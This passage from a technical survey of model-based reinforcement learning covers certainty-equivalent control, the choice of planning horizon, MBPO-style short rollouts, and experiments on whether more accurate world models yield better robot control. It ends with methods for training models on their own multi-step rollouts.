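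In the true system, the first action leaves the state at 0.109. If the agent executes the rest of the plan in open loop, nothing counteracts this remainder, and it grows by 20% a step to 0.56 after ten steps. If the agent instead replans at every step with the same inaccurate model, each action multiplies the state by 0.109, so after ten steps the state is $0.109^{10}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

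The agent does not have to replan often here. If it executes $k$ steps of each plan before replanning, each cycle multiplies the state by $0.109 \times 1.2^{k-1}$. This factor is below 1 for $k$ up to 13, so the state shrinks. With 14 or more steps, the state grows despite the replanning.

### When replanning does not help

Feedback fails if the model error destabilises the loop, as the estimated gain of 0.5 did in the earlier example. With an estimate of 0.4, executing the first plan without replanning leaves the state 9.3 away from zero, but replanning at every step repeats the overshoot and leaves it 357 away.

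Some mistakes are also irreversible. Suppose the motor can't produce an action larger than 1 in either direction. At $x = 5$, the agent needs full power just to hold the state still, and beyond 5 the state moves away whatever the agent does. If one bad plan lets the state past this point, later plans can't bring it back, however accurate they are.

In other cases, every new plan repeats the same bias. Suppose the model has the right gain but omits a constant push of 0.1, perhaps because the robot stands on a slope. Each time, the planner chooses $u = -1.2x$ and the state ends up at 0.1 instead of zero. Feedback keeps this miss from growing, but to remove it the controller has to learn from the misses, for instance by adding their average to the model's predictions.

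### Treating the estimated model as true

The planner in these examples computes its actions as if the estimated model were the true system. Control engineers call this certainty-equivalent or nominal control. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, work out what it costs when the system is linear, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t$ with random noise $w_t$, and the cost is a quadratic function of states and actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimates of $A$ and $B$, $C_{\text{nom}}$ the average cost of the certainty-equivalent controller on the true system, and $C^*$ the lowest possible average cost. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

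$$C_{\text{nom}} - C^* \le c\,\varepsilon^2 ,$$

where $c$ depends on the system and the cost.

The square appears because the optimal controller sits at the bottom of a smooth valley. The average cost has zero slope there, so changing the controller's settings by a small amount $\delta$ adds a cost proportional to $\delta^2$, and a model error of $\varepsilon$ changes the settings by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The scalar system shows both the square and its limit. Add noise to it, let the cost be the average of $x^2$, and replan at every step. An estimated gain of $b$ gives $x' = m x + w$ with $m = 1.2(1 - 1/b)$, and the average cost exceeds the lowest possible one by a share $m^2/(1-m^2)$:

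| Estimated gain (true gain 1) | Factor $m$ | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | 178% |
| 0.55 | −0.98 | 2,675% |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | unlimited |

Near the true gain, doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost. Further away, the extra cost rises much faster than the square of the error and eventually becomes unbounded.

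An earlier method by Dean and colleagues designs a robust controller, which allows for possible model error. The bound on its extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, but it holds for larger errors. The estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts the robust controller's bound tenfold and the certainty-equivalent controller's a hundredfold. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate and that ignoring the model error works better when uncertainty is small.

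Their theorem is little help in deciding which case applies to a given robot. The constant $c$ contains the fifteenth power of a number at least 1 greater than the size of $A$. For the scalar system, that power alone is more than 100,000, although the table shows that a gain error of 10% does hardly any harm.

### How far ahead to plan

Even a planner that replans at every step must choose how many steps ahead to predict. Prediction errors accumulate over a long horizon, but a short one makes the agent short-sighted. Fan and Ramadge call this the planning horizon dilemma, a term they take from a 2019 benchmark study.

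*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the dilemma as a form of overfitting. The planner may use a discount factor $\gamma_p$ lower than the task's own $\gamma$, which shortens the horizon to about $1/(1-\gamma_p)$ steps. At $\gamma_p = 0$, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the transition model has no influence and only one policy can be optimal (barring ties). As $\gamma_p$ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition model. With 10 states and 2 actions, their number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies a planner chooses among, the more the selection effect from the previous section can distort its choice.

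Let $n$ be the number of samples of each state-action pair, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma_p$. With known, non-negative rewards, the value lost is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma - \gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}\,R_{\max}}_{\text{short-sightedness}} + \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}}_{\text{model error}} .$$

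Raising $\gamma_p$ shrinks the first term and increases the second. More data shrinks only the second, so the best $\gamma_p$ rises with the amount of data. The bound is too loose for choosing a specific value of $\gamma_p$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the first term alone is 90 times the maximum reward, while the most any policy can lose is 100 times the maximum reward.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the number of trajectories, but its average stayed well below 0.99. However, these problems favour short horizons because rewards are everywhere and each action can lead to half of all the states, so an agent gains little from looking far ahead. In a maze with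 a single distant reward, a planner that looks only three steps ahead would miss it.

An engineer can choose $\gamma_p$ by cross-validation. The engineer fits one model to part of the data, computes a policy from it for each candidate value, and evaluates these policies, at the true discount factor, in a second model fitted to the rest. In the random problems, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed $\gamma_p$ at every data size. It can still give a poor choice when data are scarce, because a model fitted to few samples contains too little randomness and may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

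The same pattern appears when the model is exact but the planner can only sample from it. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot collects rocks of uncertain quality, Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. Reward was always highest at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

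### Adding a value at the end of the plan

A planner can look beyond a short horizon without more predictions if it adds an estimate of everything that follows. This terminal value $\hat V$ enters the plan's predicted value as

$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(\hat s_t, a_t) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H).$$

If the terminal value and the model were both perfect, one step of planning would be enough. In practice both contain errors, and the horizon determines how much each affects the plan.

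Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2026), in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, analyse this for certainty-equivalent control of linear systems with quadratic costs and replanning at every step. Their bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the total error. For short horizons, one can rearrange the part that depends on $H$ into a weighted average:

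$$q^{H-1}\, e_V + \big(1 - q^{H-1}\big)\, e_M , \qquad 0 < q < 1.$$

Here $e_V$ is the error in the terminal value, and $e_M$ is roughly proportional to the model error when that is small. At $H = 1$ all the weight is on the terminal value, and each further step moves weight to the model. The bound is therefore lowest at $H = 1$ if $e_V$ is smaller than $e_M$, and keeps falling as the horizon grows if $e_V$ is larger. No intermediate horizon is best, because the model's contribution levels off at $e_M$. This requires the model error to be small enough for the controller to keep the system stable.

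An "infinite" horizon need not be very long in practice. The bound falls faster once $H$ exceeds the controllability index, the smallest number of steps in which the available actions can move the system in every direction of its state space. Shi and colleagues suggest this index, or one step more, as a first guess for $H$. They simulated five random systems with 10 state variables, 2 inputs and an index of 5, and planned with 25 perturbed models. Most controllers did best at $H = 1$ or at long horizons, and performance stopped changing once $H$ was above 5. A few did slightly better at 2 or 3 steps. The simulated model errors were larger than the theorem allows, so the pattern appears to extend somewhat beyond the proof.

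With neural models and nonlinear tasks, intermediate horizons often work best. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a CEM planner on four simulated control tasks, keeping the model for each task fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, the return on three tasks was 9% to 86% below that of the default six-step planner, and planning took three to five times as long. Because a six-step planner replans at every step, it never needs the model to be accurate 20 steps ahead.

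### Short rollouts from real states

A policy trained on model rollouts faces the same dilemma. If its rollouts start where the task starts, they have to be as long as the task for the policy to learn about late states. In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the two lengths with a method they call model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It starts many short rollouts from real states that the agent has already visited, early and late ones alike:

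1. Train an ensemble of probabilistic networks on all real transitions so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store it.
3. Draw many states at random from the stored data. From each, run the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, using a randomly chosen ensemble member for each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on these imagined transitions, then return to step 2, retraining the ensemble at intervals.

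The updates use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC also learns a value estimate, which serves as a terminal value because it accounts for all the rewards after the $k$ imagined steps. With $k = 1$, the scheme is essentially Sutton's original Dyna.

A bound is supposed to justify the short rollouts. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's total-variation error on data from the policy that collected them, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the largest total-variation distance between that policy and the current one. If $J_k(\pi)$ is the value according to rollouts of length $k$, then

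$$J(\pi) \ge J_k(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(\gamma^k+2)\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

One benefit of longer rollouts here is that they follow the current policy, whereas the recorded data come from older ones. One more step reduces the first two terms by a total of $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, but it increases the last by $(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, which is always larger. Taken literally, the bound implies that $k = 0$ is best, which means not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues point out.

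The term $2\varepsilon_\pi$ is an allowance for the model being worse in states the new policy visits. To check whether this allowance is realistic, the team trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models trained on more data. They therefore replaced $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$ with the model's error under the current policy, $\varepsilon_{m'}$. One more step now helps as long as $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 11 steps if $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is 0.09, 69 steps if it is 0.05, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

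This makes rollouts of some length reasonable, but the formula is too sensitive to determine which length. Fan and Ramadge also reject its implication that a nearly perfect model calls for long rollouts. In their analysis, the error always increases with branch length, so they always favour short branches. A bound that always increases with length doesn't give a best length above zero either.

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.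 SAC learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO, so the model-generated data helped.

Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the model's errors. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns for a policy closely matched the real ones, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate them. Short rollouts probably give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

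### Choosing the length from the model's error

A model may be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others, and a fixed horizon doesn't account for this. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state using a learned estimate of how much model error accumulates around it.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of models to decide when to end a rollout. Picking a random member at each step, as MBPO does, adds the members' disagreement to the rollout as if it were noise in the real system. The paper's method, Infoprop, removes this extra randomness and tracks the total information lost to model error. It ends a rollout when a single step is more uncertain than 99% of the predictions on real data, or when the total loss passes a limit. On Hopper, the rollouts stayed close to the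 real distribution for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 steps for MBPO's schedule and at most 10 for MACURA, an earlier adaptive method.

On several tasks, policies trained this way performed as well as or better than MACURA's, and clearly better than MBPO's. On a simulated humanoid, however, learning became unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value estimate overfits and that the networks lose their ability to learn, so accurate long rollouts are not enough for a good policy.

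Other recent systems use very different rollout lengths. *WIMLE* (2026) sets the length for each task by trial and error, between 1 and 8 steps. It remained stable at up to 40 steps on a humanoid hurdle task, but the benefit of extra steps diminished. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) adds a few imagined steps to the end of each real trajectory of a walking robot, then resumes from the last real state. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies that take images and language as input, and it produced better policies with rollouts of 50 environment steps than with 25 or 10. The method handles actions in groups of five, so 50 steps presumably require only ten predictions in a row. Rollout lengths in environment steps are therefore not comparable between systems.

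Rollout length matters for training the model, too, if the training loss covers several steps of its own predictions. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stop each training rollout when the members of an ensemble disagree too much, so the rollouts lengthen as the model improves. They compared this with fixed lengths on recordings of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, in simulation:

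| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Prediction steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive, up to 32 steps | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Short training rollouts gave the lowest error over 32 steps and the highest over 160. The adaptive scheme had the lowest long-range error and needed 72% fewer prediction steps than the 32-step scheme.

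### When even one imagined step does harm

Shortening a rollout limits how far errors accumulate, but it doesn't correct the error in a single prediction. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) studied seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks on which MBPO had done no better than a random policy. Their version of MBPO used one-step rollouts, so errors could not compound. These tasks use the same physics simulator as the ones where MBPO had done well.

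They found two causes. The first was that MBPO's networks predict the reward together with the next state, and the two have very different scales on these tasks, so the loss gave the reward too little weight. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero for states that earned much more. Because the model generated 95% of the policy's training data, the value estimate collapsed as well. The second cause was the common practice of predicting the change in state instead of the next state itself. Nagabandi and colleagues had good reasons for doing this on their robots, but on the humanoid it greatly increased the variance of the predictions.

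The fix is to rescale rewards and states separately and to predict the next state directly. Both changes were needed. With them, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks and did no worse than before on six tasks where it already worked. On the other two, both with a one-legged hopper, part of the problem was a contact sensor whose readings jump, which a Gaussian prediction represents badly. Without that sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on standing but not on hopping.

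Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MACURA and another method that rejects or penalises uncertain imagined data on the standing humanoid. Both performed at the level of a random policy until the model itself was repaired.

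## Experiments on whether better prediction gives better control

Worked examples show that planning with an accurate model can produce bad plans and that planning with an inaccurate one can produce good plans, but they don't show how often either happens. Several experiments have measured both prediction accuracy and control performance for the same models. Accuracy matched control performance fairly well when researchers measured it on states and actions like those in a good plan, but often matched it poorly otherwise.

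### Likelihood and reward

In the 2020 study that introduced the term "objective mismatch", Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cartpole and 2,400 of Half-cheetah with the method of Chua and colleagues, in which a CEM planner uses probabilistic networks to choose actions. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded transitions with the average reward the planner obtained with it.

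Models with higher likelihood on trajectories from expert controllers tended to lead to higher reward, though with much scatter. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on transitions spread across the whole state space. This difference fits the planning bound, which depends only on errors in the states that the best and the chosen policies visit.

The result on expert data has limited practical use, because an engineer who has expert trajectories already has a controller that can do the task. For Half-cheetah, the correlation may also be partly an artefact. Some early trials ended in a failure from which the robot could not recover, so the models fall into two clusters, which can produce a correlation even if likelihood does not rank the models within either cluster.

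Lambert and colleagues also trained cartpole models and ran the planner after every pass over the data. The reward rose and then fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes. The usual practice of keeping the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a worse controller than one available much earlier in training.

To test how weakly likelihood constrains reward, the team then deliberately damaged a good cartpole model. An optimiser adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimise the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on validation data fell. Unlike an adversarial plan, which exploits errors a model already has, this attack added new ones. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The validation data came from the planner's own earlier runs, so high likelihood even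 on data that resembles the plans does not rule out a bad controller. The experiment proves that models with high likelihood and low reward exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them, since the optimiser was searching for one.

### Near and far goals in Two-Room

In August 2026, Singh found a similar split between near and far goals in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. In Two-Room, a point-like agent has to reach a position in one of two rooms joined by a door. Singh planned with three models: the published LeWorldModel weights, and two models trained independently, one before and one after Singh corrected several errors in how the training data reached the network. A near goal was the agent's position 25 frames later in a recorded trajectory, and a far goal was its position 100 frames later.

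| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps | Final distance from far goals, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| After corrections | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

(An error of 1 is as bad as predicting that nothing moves. The arena is about 192 units across.)

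On near goals, success rises as the model's error falls. On far goals, the least accurate model does best by a wide margin, and within 50 steps the two more accurate models leave the agent farther from the goal, on average, than random actions do. Singh's episode records show that the agent overshoots. Tripling the number of steps raises the least accurate model's success by 26 points and hardly helps the others.

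Singh suggests, without testing it, that a more accurate model may give the planner a sharper cost surface, so that CEM settles on nearly maximal actions, which the cost does not penalise until the end of the horizon. But accuracy may not be the cause, because the models also differ in other ways, and three models are too few to separate the effects. The least accurate model receives one frame as input, while the other two receive three. It also had a different learning rate and a weaker regularising term than the corrected model.

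Each model also comes from a single training run, and each success rate from only 50 episodes. The differences on far goals are still too large to be explained by chance in which episodes were chosen. The released weights failed in 23 episodes where the least accurate model succeeded, and succeeded in 2 where it failed. The evidence that accuracy helped on near goals is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help on far ones, because even the largest difference on near goals, 78% against 94%, just misses the usual threshold for significance.

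The far goals are also unusual. No trajectory in the dataset is longer than 101 frames, and in nearly all that reach this length, the policy that collected the data ran out of time. A far goal is therefore usually the place where a failing policy happened to stop. Singh also measured only one-step error in this comparison, and multi-step error might have ranked the models correctly.

### Video models that look right and video models that follow actions

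Many recent robotics systems use large video generators as their predictive models. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) argues that the quality of a robot's predictions matters only as far as it helps the robot act. But most tests of video generators score how the clips look.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts such generators into a closed loop. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes several action sequences. The video generator predicts what the agent would see under each one, and the vision-language model uses these predictions to choose a plan. The tasks include identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, and moving objects with a robot arm.

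Attractive images did not guarantee success on the object task. Success was associated with what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, which measures how closely the views predicted for given actions resemble the true ones. Since controllability is itself a measure of prediction accuracy, the experiment shows that the look of a video is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, not that accurate prediction is useless for control.

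Further training on recorded actions and the views that followed them usually improved both controllability and success. For Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, this training raised success from 58% to 63% on the object task and from 38% to 45% in navigation. The vision-language model without a video generator scored 50% on the object task and 35% in navigation. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes only text instructions, had the best score on the object task, 65%, without this training, so success depends on more than fine control over actions.

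Prediction helped much less with the robot arm. The vision-language model succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes alone and 46.5% with the best video generator, a difference of four episodes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. But the same generator raised a weaker policy's success rate from 24% to 45%. How much a prediction helps depends on what the agent would have done without it, so a small gain over a strong policy does not prove that the predictions were bad.

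*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. This score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the value of a model's videos as training data for robot policies, and 0.360 with success in planning. The last two correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they are based on only six models, and with six points a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be chance. In the planning test, the video model also received a written instruction instead of a sequence of actions, and a second network inferred the actions from the generated video, so a failure could come from either network.

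*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended three video models to predict the images of a touch sensor as well. It compared two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR and SSIM, with success at plugging in an HDMI connector and lifting a bottle in simulation. It also measured how well the predicted timing of contact matched the real timing.

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | Contact timing | HDMI connector | Bottle |
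|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 21.3 | 0.746 | 97.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Vidar | 14.0 | 0.278 | 95.3% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genie Envisioner | 13.4 | 0.456 | 87.6% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Genie Envisioner has a higher SSIM than Vidar but never inserted the connector. Jin and colleagues conclude that image similarity does not reliably track control and that contact timing is more informative. But PSNR and contact timing rank the models in the same order, which matches their success on the connector. Three models are too few to show which measure is best. None of the measures explains why all three models failed to lift the bottle, which a policy that predicts no future images lifted in 8 of 10 trials.

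Another experiment by the same team gives clearer evidence that accurate prediction improves control. In a task where a robot had to reposition a bottle, they gave the network that chooses the actions the true future frames, as if the model had predicted them perfectly. The robot succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 32% without any future frames and 33% with the true frames in shuffled order. Perfect prediction would therefore about double the success rate in this task, though a third of attempts would still fail.

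### Learned models for training and testing policies

Jin and colleagues also used seven learned models as training environments. They used reinforcement learning inside each model to improve π0.5, a large policy that chooses actions directly from camera images and instructions. With three reward functions and two tasks, this made 42 runs. All 42 resulting policies did better than the original π0.5 when tested in the real simulator. The best success rates were 75% at pressing a bell, up from 44%, and 71% at repositioning a bottle, up from 55%. Training in the simulator itself gave 87% and 79%.

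Imperfect models were therefore good enough to improve a policy, but the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement. Each run used one random seed, and the reported figure is the best that any saved version of the policy achieved on the test episodes. Picking the best version this way could by itself explain an increase from 55% to 56%, but it could hardly explain one of 31 points.

More accurate models did not always make better environments. Three of the seven models also have scores for how closely the predicted robot arm follows its true path in this simulator: 0.48 for Ctrl-World, 0.36 for IRASim and 0.29 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. With a learned visual reward, Ctrl-World produced the best policies of the three on both tasks, but Cosmos-Predict 2.5 produced better policies than IRASim despite predicting the arm's movements less accurately.

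A learned model can also be used to test a finished policy without a robot. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built for this purpose and released in October. The policy starts from a real observation, then chooses its actions using only the model's predictions of images from several cameras and the state of the robot's joints. Wang and colleagues ran three policies on four tasks and compared the success rates in the model with those on the real robot. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano.

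In this case, the model that predicted better was also more useful. ProWorld scored higher overall than Ctrl-World on a test with three camera views. The largest relative difference was in predicting the robot arm's path, where ProWorld's score was five times Ctrl-World's. On WorldArena's single-camera test, ProWorld predicted the arm's path most accurately, although four of the five competing models had better image quality.

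A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure, and may predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. To correct this, Wang and colleagues replayed successful trajectories in a physics simulator, shifted the gripper so that it missed the object, and added the results to the training data. The correlation improved only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the bias fell more noticeably. By their fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would have appeared to succeed 34% of the time before the change and 27% after it, so a model can greatly overestimate weak policies even when the correlation is high.

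The correlation of 0.95 overstates how useful the model would be for planning, for two reasons. The 12 points come from only four tasks, so a model can get a high correlation by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it does not rank the policies correctly within any task. More importantly, the three policies were fixed in advance, so the test involved no search that could exploit the model's errors.

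### Comparison with a policy that does not predict

Even a closed-loop success rate does not show whether prediction helped, because a policy that acts directly on its observations might have done as well. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* that researchers rarely check this. Of the 160 benchmarks they catalogued, 113 measure success at executed tasks, but usually for one policy at a time, and 43 score predictions or generated videos that no agent acts on. Only four, including World-in-World and WorldArena, turn predictions into actions and score the result.

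The survey counts only 11 benchmarks that explicitly compare a world model with a direct policy. Even that count is high, since the survey's own tables list at least five of the 11 as tests that execute no actions. In one of these, a system infers the hidden masses of objects from their collisions.

Jena and colleagues want benchmarks to run both kinds of policy on the same tasks, with the same feedback and definition of success. They also want the difference reported separately for each ability. Prediction should help most when objects are hidden from view or a task takes many steps, and an average over all tasks could conceal this.

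Existing comparisons do not meet that standard. On the two WorldArena tasks, π0.5 succeeded 77% and 66% of the time, while the best of the six video-based planners reached 20% and 35%. But π0.5 is a different system with its own extensive training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of prediction. World-in-World comes closer because it runs the same vision-language model with and without a video generator, but the version with a generator does much more computation. With one of the generators, raising the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased success on the object task from 53% to 61%. A fair comparison would give the version without a generator similar extra computation, for example by letting it consider several answers before it acts.

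### How to evaluate a model meant for planning

Closed-loop trials are the most reliable measurement because they include the planner's search and the corrections made by replanning. Measurements that need fewer resources are useful for comparing many models during development, and they vary in how well they predict closed-loop results.

Of these measures, multi-step error under the planner's own actions has the best theoretical support, because the planning bound depends on errors along the chosen plan. But none of these experiments compares it with planning success across a range of models. The closest measure is the controllability score in World-in-World. The choice of actions affects the measured error. Singh's planner holds one action constant for five steps, whereas the recorded actions vary from step to step. The corrected model's one-step error was 0.068 on recorded actions and 0.116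 on constant ones.

A low multi-step error does not guarantee that the planner will choose good plans. When Feng and colleagues halved the error on Push-T, success hardly changed. A more direct test is to execute a sample of plans and check whether the model ranks them correctly, as Jia and colleagues did on Metaworld. The sample should include plans from the end of a search, because the model that Liu and colleagues tested chose among those no better than chance. ProWorld's results suggest that comparing policies inside a model can work very well, but only for policies not optimised against that model.

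Closed-loop experiments need many episodes to measure success rates precisely. A model that succeeds in 42 of 50 episodes has a measured success rate of 84%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. A model that fails all ten of its trials could still have a true success rate of 28%. Distinguishing a success rate of 84% from one of 94% takes about 150 episodes per model. Success in simulation also may not carry over to hardware. Across six models, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.35 between success in one simulator and success on a real robot. The true correlation could even be negative, because the sample was so small and many of the models never succeeded on the robot.

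The details of the test can affect the results more than the model does. With the same weights and the same 50 starting points in Two-Room, the released LeWorldModel reached 84% of its goals when each goal was the agent's position 25 frames later in the original recording. It reached only 8% when the goal was the target the agent had been heading for in that recording, even with three times as many steps. For three training runs, Singh also tested models in a simplified copy of Two-Room that looked almost the same to a person. Planning was worse than random there because the images were far outside the training data. Comparing the test and training images in the encoder's feature space would have revealed the problem immediately.

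Finally, a result for one trained model may not hold for another. In an experiment planned in advance, Singh used 110 matched pairs to test whether goals in the other room are harder to reach than equally distant goals in the same room. With the first model, success was 39 points higher in the same room, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. After Singh corrected the scale of the actions, the difference fell to 13 points. With the corrected model, success was 6 points higher in the other room, and the difference was no longer significant.

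## Training a model for the decisions it will support

A low prediction loss does not guarantee good plans, so many researchers have tried changing the loss. Some still train the model to predict states, but on its own rollouts, because a planner will use the model to generate rollouts. Others train it to get values, rewards or the final policy right, and accept errors in predicted states when they do no harm.

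*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers on such "decision-aware" training and sorts them into four groups. Distribution correction gives more weight to the data that matter to the current policy. Value equivalence requires the model to produce correct values instead of correct states. Control as inference derives the training of the model and the policy from a single probabilistic problem. Differentiable planning trains the model by passing the gradient of the final result back through the planner.

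### Training on the model's own rollouts

The obvious way to reduce multi-step error is to minimise it directly:

$$L_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \|s_t - \hat s_t\|^2, \qquad \hat s_0 = s_0,\; \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f_\theta(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

Training a model on multi-step rollouts is difficult even when the model is linear and has no actions. The predicted state after $t$ steps is $\hat s_t = A^t s_0$, so the loss is no longer convex in $A$, and the gradients explode or vanish over long rollouts.

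Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, avoid the difficulty with a method called Data as Demonstrator:

1. Fit a model to the recorded transitions.
2. Roll it out from the start of each recorded trajectory.
3. Pair each predicted state $\hat s_t$ with the recorded next state $s_{t+1}$, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Refit the model on all the data and return to step 2. At the end, keep the model with the lowest error on validation trajectories.

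Each refit is an ordinary regression, and the method needs no new data from the real system. A companion paper by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, applied it to a toy car on a track. A standard method fitted a linear model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.012, which multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps. The new method lowered the eigenvalue to 0.999 and the 300-step error from 0.54 to 0.03, on a scale where the whole track has length 1. On a second recording the gain was small, and at some horizons the standard model was better. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to systems with actions and uses the models to control simulated and physical robots.

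However, the added pairs are not true transitions. In the scalar system $x' = 1.2x + u$, a predicted state that is 0.1 too high would lead to a next state that is 0.12 too high, but the training target has no error. The model therefore learns to shrink errors that the system amplifies. This helps it forecast along a recorded trajectory, but may hide an instability that a controller has to counteract. If the system is deterministic and the model becomes exact, its rollouts match the recordings and the conflict disappears.

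Talvitie worked out when this kind of training helps planning. In his version, hallucinated replay, the model and the real system run side by side under the same actions, and the model learns to predict the real next state from its own current one. Suppose that the system is deterministic, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the model outputs probabilities. Then the average error in the value of a $T$-step rollout is at most

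$$2R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat p(s_{t+1} \mid \hat s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The usual one-step bound uses the true state $s_t$ instead of $\hat s_t$. It also has an extra factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, because it assumes that a rollout never recovers from a mistake. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never looser than this one.

The bound covers only deterministic systems and actions chosen without looking at the state. If a fair coin lands and then stays as it fell, a perfect model will show tails in half the cases where the real coin shows heads. Hallucinated replay then trains the model to predict heads after tails, as if the coin could turn over by itself. The same thing happens in a deterministic system if the policy makes random choices separately in the model and in reality. CEM's candidate sequences meet the condition on actions, but a feedback policy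 does not.

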